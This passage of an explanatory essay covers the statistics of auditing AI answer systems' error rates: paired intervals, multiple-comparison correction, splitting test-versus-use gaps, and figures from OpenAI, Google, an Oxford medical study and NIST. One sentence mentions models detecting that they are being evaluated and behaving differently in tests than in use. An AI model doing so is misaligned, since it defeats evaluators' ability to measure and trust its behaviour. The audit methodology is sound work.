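This gives a difference of 3 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 5.6. The paired standard error is 80% of the unpaired one. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) used the same formula to compare language models before and after extra training, and its paired standard errors were 18% to 91% of the unpaired ones.

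Researchers disagree about the best paired interval for small samples. *Position* found that only Bayesian methods were reliable. Arawjo later found that an adjustment by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method in *Position*. The adjustment adds one to *b*, one to *c* and two to *n*. With 500 questions it makes little difference, and the interval becomes 0.3 to 5.7 points.

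*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) is a good example to copy. Every system answered the same 1,273 questions. The study reports Wilson intervals, exact McNemar tests and intervals from 10,000 paired resamplings, and the researchers had written down these methods before collecting the data.

An auditor who compares many systems will find some gaps by luck. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a test of about 14,000 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, would each have been significant in a single unpaired test but were not after a correction for the 36 possible comparisons. Results for individual questions weren't public, so Chandrahas could not use a paired test, which might have confirmed some of these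 gaps.

The correction, Holm's method, compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value is above its threshold. Four systems make six pairwise comparisons, so the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.8%. The p-value of 3.6% for A and B would not be low enough.

If the grader is automated, the auditor should correct each system's error rate using a re-check sample of that system's answers, and should keep both systems' answers to each question together when resampling.

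### Comparing over time

The same paired test can compare one system at two dates, if the auditor asks the same questions and grades both sets of answers the same way. It is best to save the old answers and regrade them alongside the new ones, in case the grader has changed.

An auditor who draws a fresh random sample from the log each month has to use the unpaired comparison, and a change in the error rate may come from a change in what users ask rather than a change in the product. In the earlier example with three kinds of question, the overall error rate was 7.8%. If breaking news grew from 10% to 20% of questions and the other two kinds shrank by equal amounts, the rate would rise to about 10% without any change in the product. Repeating a fixed set of questions alongside the fresh sample helps separate the two causes. An auditor who updates the figure continuously needs a confidence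 sequence instead of an ordinary confidence interval.

Oumi's accuracy figures for AI Overviews rose from 85% in October to 91% in February. If it had compared 4,000 answers from each round, the standard error of the difference, even without pairing, would be:

√( 0.15 × 0.85 / 4,000 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 4,000 ) = 0.72 points

The rise of 6 points is more than eight standard errors. That calculation uses too many questions, because Oumi compared the rounds only on questions for which it had usable overviews and citations both times. With 1,609 questions, the number of overviews in its diagrams, the rise would still be more than five standard errors. As few as 225 questions would be enough to distinguish it from chance.

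Chance therefore doesn't explain the improvement, and the serious doubts are about the questions and the grading. Problems with either would affect the two error rates more than the change between them. If faulty reference answers added 3 points to the error rate in both rounds, the true rates would be 12% and 6%, and the improvement would still be 6 points. Grading could create a false improvement only if it changed between rounds. If the true error rate had stayed at 15%, a grader that caught every error in October would have had to miss 40% of them in February. That is possible, since a new model may write in a different style, but a real improvement on this kind of question is much more likely.

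### A model audit statement

A published error rate needs enough detail for a reader to judge what it covers. This statement describes an invented audit:

> This audit estimates how often the assistant gave wrong answers to questions that users in Britain typed in English between 1 and 31 March 2026. We drew a simple random sample of 2,000 answers from the company's log, which leaves out conversations users had deleted. We counted an answer as wrong if it contained at least one false claim, and as seriously wrong if acting on it could cost the user money or harm their health. Two graders with no ties to the company judged each answer separately, and a third decided the 130 cases on which they disagreed. Of the 1,940 answers they could grade, 175 were wrong (9.0%, 95% Wilson interval 7.8% to 10.4%), including 58 that were seriously wrong (3.0%, interval 2.3% to 3.8%). The company had failed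 to save the other 60 answers, and the error rate in the full sample would be 8.8% if all of those were right and 11.8% if all were wrong. The intervals account only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the graders or the effect of choosing another definition. The company switched to a new model on 18 March, so these rates are averages over two versions and may not apply to the current one.

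## Company-reported accuracy and accuracy in use

The assistant in the earlier sampling example had a true error rate of 7.8%. Suppose the company had tested it before release on 900 questions, 300 each on simple facts, on health and money, and on breaking news. The company found 2%, 7% and 20% of the answers wrong and reported an overall error rate of 9.7%. In real use the assistant does worse on every kind of question, with 3%, 10% and 30% of answers wrong. Its overall error rate is lower than the company reported only because most users ask about simple facts and few ask about breaking news.

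### Why the two rates differ

Apart from the mix of questions, the differences come from the conditions under which the system answers and the grader judges.

People who use the same assistant may get different models, with different error rates. On ChatGPT traffic with web search switched on, OpenAI found a major factual error in 4.8% of answers from gpt-5-thinking and 11.6% of answers from gpt-5-main, the quicker model. The model can also depend on the type of account. In August 2026, OpenAI gave subscribers to its more expensive plans an updated GPT-5.6 Sol and everyone else a new default model, presumably the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that update, Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors on fact-heavy prompts than an older model, and Luna about 30% fewer, so Luna's error rate was about 1.75 times Sol's (0.7 / 0.4). The gap was much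 smaller on financial, medical and legal prompts. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, the share of those answers with an error fell by 68% for Sol and 62% for Luna, which makes Luna's rate about 1.2 times Sol's.

Test questions also tend to be complete and carefully worded, while real users mistype, leave out details and ask several things at once. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes more than 500 test runs of 14 leading models working as agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. The agents often coped with server failures but could fail when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Answering a question is usually simpler than carrying out a task, so wording may matter less for answer systems.

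A company may grade answers by a different standard from the auditor's, or report accuracy when the reader wants an error rate. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, one model got 22% of SimpleQA's questions right and 26% wrong, while another got 24% right and 75% wrong. The error rates differed so much because the first model declined to answer far more often.

Test questions can leak into a model's training data. If 40% of the questions have leaked and the model gets all of those right, a reported error rate of 5% means an error rate of 8.3% on the questions it hasn't seen (5 / 0.6). SimpleQA's questions and answers have been public since 2024, so an assistant that searches the web might also find the answers during the test.

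The EBU and BBC audit found significant accuracy problems in 20% of ChatGPT's answers, but that figure was probably too high by the time it was published in October 2025. Journalists had collected the answers in May and June, when free users mostly got GPT-4o. In August, OpenAI released gpt-5-main, which its *GPT-5 System Card* lists as GPT-4o's successor. On OpenAI's own measure, the share of answers with a major error fell from 20.6% with GPT-4o to 11.6% with gpt-5-main.

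The EBU and BBC's 20% is close to OpenAI's 20.6%, but this is weak evidence that either is right. In the audit, journalists graded answers about the news, while OpenAI's figure covers ChatGPT traffic in general. Two such totals can easily agree by accident, as the example at the start of this section shows.

### Splitting the gap

An auditor who has error rates for each kind of question can separate the effect of the mix from the effect of the conditions. For each kind of question *i*, let *tᵢ* be its share of the test and *uᵢ* its share of real use. Let *aᵢ* be the error rate in the test and *bᵢ* the error rate in use. Then:

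rate in use − rate in test = Σ(*uᵢ* − *tᵢ*)*aᵢ* + Σ*uᵢ*(*bᵢ* − *aᵢ*)

The first sum, the part due to the mix, is how much the test's error rate would change if the test had the same mix of questions as real use. The second sum, the part due to conditions, is how much worse the system does on the same kinds of question in real use.

| | Share of test | Share of use | Wrong in test | Wrong in use | Due to mix | Due to conditions |
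|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 33.3% | 60% | 2% | 3% | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Health and money | 33.3% | 30% | 7% | 10% | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Breaking news | 33.3% | 10% | 20% | 30% | −4.7 | +1.0 |
| All questions | 100% | 100% | 9.7% | 7.8% | −4.4 | +2.5 |

The realistic mix lowers the error rate by 4.4 points and the conditions raise it by 2.5, so the auditor's rate is only 1.9 points below the company's. If the company had used a realistic mix, it would have reported 5.3%, and the auditor's 7.8% would have been nearly 50% higher than that.

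The split depends on the order of the steps, and the formula above changes the mix first. If the auditor changes the conditions first, the conditions add 4.7 points and the mix subtracts 6.5. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa proposed averaging the results of the two orders, which here gives +3.6 for the conditions and −5.4 for the mix. For an audit, changing the mix first is probably more useful, because the conditions part is then the number of extra errors users face per 100 questions.

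Each part also has its own margin of error. Suppose the auditor graded 1,000 answers from the log, in proportion to the mix. With those and the company's 900, the 95% interval for the effect of conditions would run from about 0.4 to 4.6 points. That would be enough to show that conditions raise the error rate, but the interval is too wide to show by how much.

The "conditions" part also includes the effect of any differences between questions within a group. For example, users may ask about stories from the last hour, while the test used stories from the last week. Settings and wording would then explain little of the increase from 20% to 30% on breaking news. Finer groups reduce this problem but need bigger samples.

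The auditor can find out which condition matters by changing one at a time. For example, the auditor could run the company's own test questions through the live product, then reword them as users would, then grade the same answers by a different standard. Wang and colleagues isolated one such change by comparing chat products with their APIs.

### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI's 2025 chart is unusual because it describes real ChatGPT traffic. Its most quotable figure, 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking, is the share of answers with a *major* error. The chart also reports 7.2 correct claims per answer and 4.5% of claims wrong, or about 0.34 wrong claims per answer. As many as 34% of answers could therefore contain a wrong claim, if none contained more than one.

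Some of the improvement also came from making fewer claims. GPT-4o made about 7.8 claims per answer and gpt-5-main about 6.5, so wrong claims per answer fell by 38%, while the share of claims that were wrong fell by only 26%.

An AI model with web access graded the claims. OpenAI had people judge some of the same claims, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. But the people can't have been checking a random sample of gpt-5-thinking's claims. In a random sample, the grader would have flagged only about 4.5% of claims, so 25% disagreement would mean that people flagged, and the grader passed, at least 20% of them. That is the opposite of what OpenAI found, so the 75% can't be used to correct the published rates.

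Later figures for the same model look very different. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows* reports numbers from the GPT-5.2 system card, from prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations:

| gpt-5-thinking | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chart | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.2 card, as Aigazine reports it | 1.1% | 7.3% |

One rate fell by three-quarters and the other rose by half, which an improvement in the model is unlikely to explain. More likely, the later test split answers into more claims, used different prompts, or defined a major error differently. The model may also have changed, since OpenAI warns in its newer cards that figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. Figures from different cards therefore don't reliably show a trend.

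OpenAI's 2026 cards are less useful to someone who wants an error rate. The August card used fact-heavy prompts, conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. OpenAI says that it chose them to be hard and that the results "do not reflect production prevalence". The card's text gives only relative improvements, and a 60% reduction could mean a drop from 30% to 12% or from 3% to 1.2%.

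OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) tests for factual errors only on conversations that users had flagged. It measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user complained about. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) lists only the same test under hallucinations.

Flagged conversations are good for checking whether a company has fixed known faults, but they can badly distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models each consistently get 5% of questions wrong, but never the same questions as each other. If the company builds a test from the errors that users of the older model flagged, the older model gets every question wrong and the newer one gets every question right, although the two are equally accurate. Real models share many weaknesses and fail less consistently, so the distortion will be smaller, but it still favours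 the newer model whenever the flagged conversations came from users of the older one.

The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra's hallucination rate "fell from 12.2% to 4.2%" compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. If those numbers come from the flagged conversations, they aren't the rates users encounter, which OpenAI expects to be much lower. OpenAI may well be right, but the scribe audit by Fox and colleagues found the opposite pattern.

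### Google's 28% and Oumi's 9%

Google and Anthropic have mostly reported scores on fixed sets of factual questions. As a result, two error rates for Google seem to contradict each other. Oumi found that 9% of AI Overviews were wrong after Google switched to Gemini 3, while the press has also cited an internal Google figure of 28% for Gemini 3.

The 28% apparently describes the model answering from memory. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it announced a score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of what a model knows without searching, which leaves about 28%. If the figure comes from that result, it also includes any questions the model declined to answer, so the share it got wrong would be somewhat lower.

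The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that OpenAI designed SimpleQA for models without internet access, and that Google says its results are more accurate with search than with the model's knowledge alone. AI Overviews can search, and since the two sets of questions overlap heavily, search is the obvious explanation for most of the 19-point gap. If The Decoder is right that AI Overviews were probably running a less capable Flash version of Gemini 3, search must also have made up for the weaker model.

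So Google's internal figure was too high as a guide to AI Overviews, at least on questions like these. This doesn't show that Oumi's figure was right, given the doubts about Oumi's reference answers and grading.

A third kind of figure, the "hallucination rate", adds to the confusion. The Decoder also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3's in an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm divides wrong answers by all the questions a model failed to get right, including refusals. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 44 wrong, and refuses 6. Its hallucination rate is 88% (44 / 50). If it then refuses 19 of the questions it used to get wrong, the rate falls by 38 points to 50%, though it gets no more questions right. That is a real improvement for users, but the share of all questions it answers wrongly falls by only 19 points, from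 44% to 25%.

### Medical decisions with and without people

In 2025, Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues released a University of Oxford study that found the largest known gap between AI accuracy in a test and in conditions closer to real use. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and 1,298 people in Britain had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use any source they liked.

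When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than people who used their own sources.

The scenarios were the same on both sides, so the entire 60-point gap comes from how the models were tested, not from the mix of questions. Part of the problem in the conversations was that users often left out details that mattered, and sometimes left a relevant condition out of their final answer even though the model had mentioned it.

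The study measured what people concluded, not what the system told them, so the 65% failure rate isn't the error rate of the models' answers. An auditor checking those conversations could have passed many answers that did the user no good. The models' 5% failure rate when tested alone was far too low as a guide to how often people would go wrong.

The participants weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully than someone reading about it. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but test scores aren't a safe basis for assuming so. The Oxford researchers also had an AI model play the patient, and those conversations did not predict how real people would do.

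NIST plans to include people in some of its tests. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a pilot programme with three levels of testing. Model testing checks whether a system performs as advertised, red-teaming is an attempt to make it misbehave, and field testing has people use it in realistic scenarios. Experts annotate the results, and the testers give their own views. The programme doesn't certify products. Mark Przybocki, who heads the responsible NIST division, told the publication that a single number is often not enough to describe how well an AI system performs.

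### NIST on monitoring and undisclosed questions

Many companies test AI systems before release, but how to measure them afterwards is far less settled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), prepared for NIST, draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. It describes wide agreement that someone should monitor AI systems in use, but says that the methods and even the vocabulary for doing so are still at an early stage.

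Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. An error rate belongs mainly under "functionality", which covers whether the system continues to work as intended. Their open questions include how often to measure and how to balance automated checks with human ones. Survey statistics can answer both reasonably well, using the formulas for repeated looks and re-check samples. They also report that organisations share little information about their data, their models and what has gone wrong, an obstacle that survey statistics does less to address.

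Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests than in use. An auditor who draws answers from the usage log avoids this problem, because the users who asked those questions weren't testing the system.

NIST has started a separate programme, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, to address the problem of leaked questions. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them on data it keeps private, then publishes the results. A model can't have trained on questions that nobody outside NIST has seen. An auditor could also estimate the effect of leaks by comparing a model's error rates on public and hidden questions of the same kind and difficulty. In the earlier example, the two rates would be 5% and 8.3%.

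For now the programme has little bearing on answer systems. It began in July 2026, and its first three tasks are about image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. Participation is voluntary, so companies that expect a poor result can stay away. The programme also tests models through an interface that NIST specifies rather than through the products people use. NIST warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

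Hidden questions also have a drawback, because nobody outside NIST can check them or their reference answers for mistakes. Researchers found SimpleQA's faulty reference answers because the questions were public. One solution is to publish each batch of questions after retiring it, which would let outsiders find mistakes, though only after the batch had been used.

### Too high, too low and unknown

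Tests have missed in both directions, so there is no standard margin that an outsider could add to a company's figure to correct it.

| Test | Closer to use | The test's error rate was |
|---|---|---|
| Models through their APIs | Chat products were 3.4 points less accurate | Too low |
| Multiple-choice questions about the news | Chatbots were 16 to 17 points less accurate in their own words | Too low |
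| Models alone missed the medical condition in 5% of cases | People using them missed it in over 65% | Far too low as a guide to users' decisions |
| Gemini 3, apparently without search: 28% wrong | AI Overviews: 9% wrong | Too high for AI Overviews |
| Librarians on prepared questions: 38% wrong | Librarians on a random sample of real questions: under 10% wrong | Probably too high |
| ChatGPT on conversations that users flagged | No published figure | Too high, OpenAI expects |
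| ChatGPT traffic in 2025: 4.8% to 22.0% with a major error | No outside audit of the same traffic | Unknown |

The top three rows compare the same questions under different conditions, and in all three the error rate was higher under realistic conditions. Tests overstated the error rate when they withheld a tool that the product has or used unusual questions. These few studies suggest a rough rule that testing the bare model on tidy questions will understate a product's error rate if the questions are typical, and may overstate it if they are unusually hard.

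### Who could settle it

Google's objection that outside audits use the wrong questions is fair, and OpenAI makes the same point about its own hard prompts. In the example at the start of this section, the mix of questions alone changed the error rate by 4.4 points.

The auditors reply that only the companies know the right questions to ask, and that any company keeping its log private can make the same objection to every audit. OpenAI's 2025 chart shows that a company can measure errors on its own traffic. But OpenAI didn't publish the answers it graded, so outsiders couldn't check the grading.

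Companies have good privacy reasons not to hand over conversations, but they could settle much of the dispute by publishing a table showing what share of questions falls under each topic, on each type of account, with search on and off. The table wouldn't reveal what any individual had asked, provided the company merged the smallest groups.

Outsiders could do most of the rest. An auditor who tested the live product with realistic questions could measure the 3%, 10% and 30% error rates in the example, but would need the shares to calculate the overall rate of 7.8%. Without them, the overall rate could be anything from 3% to 30%.
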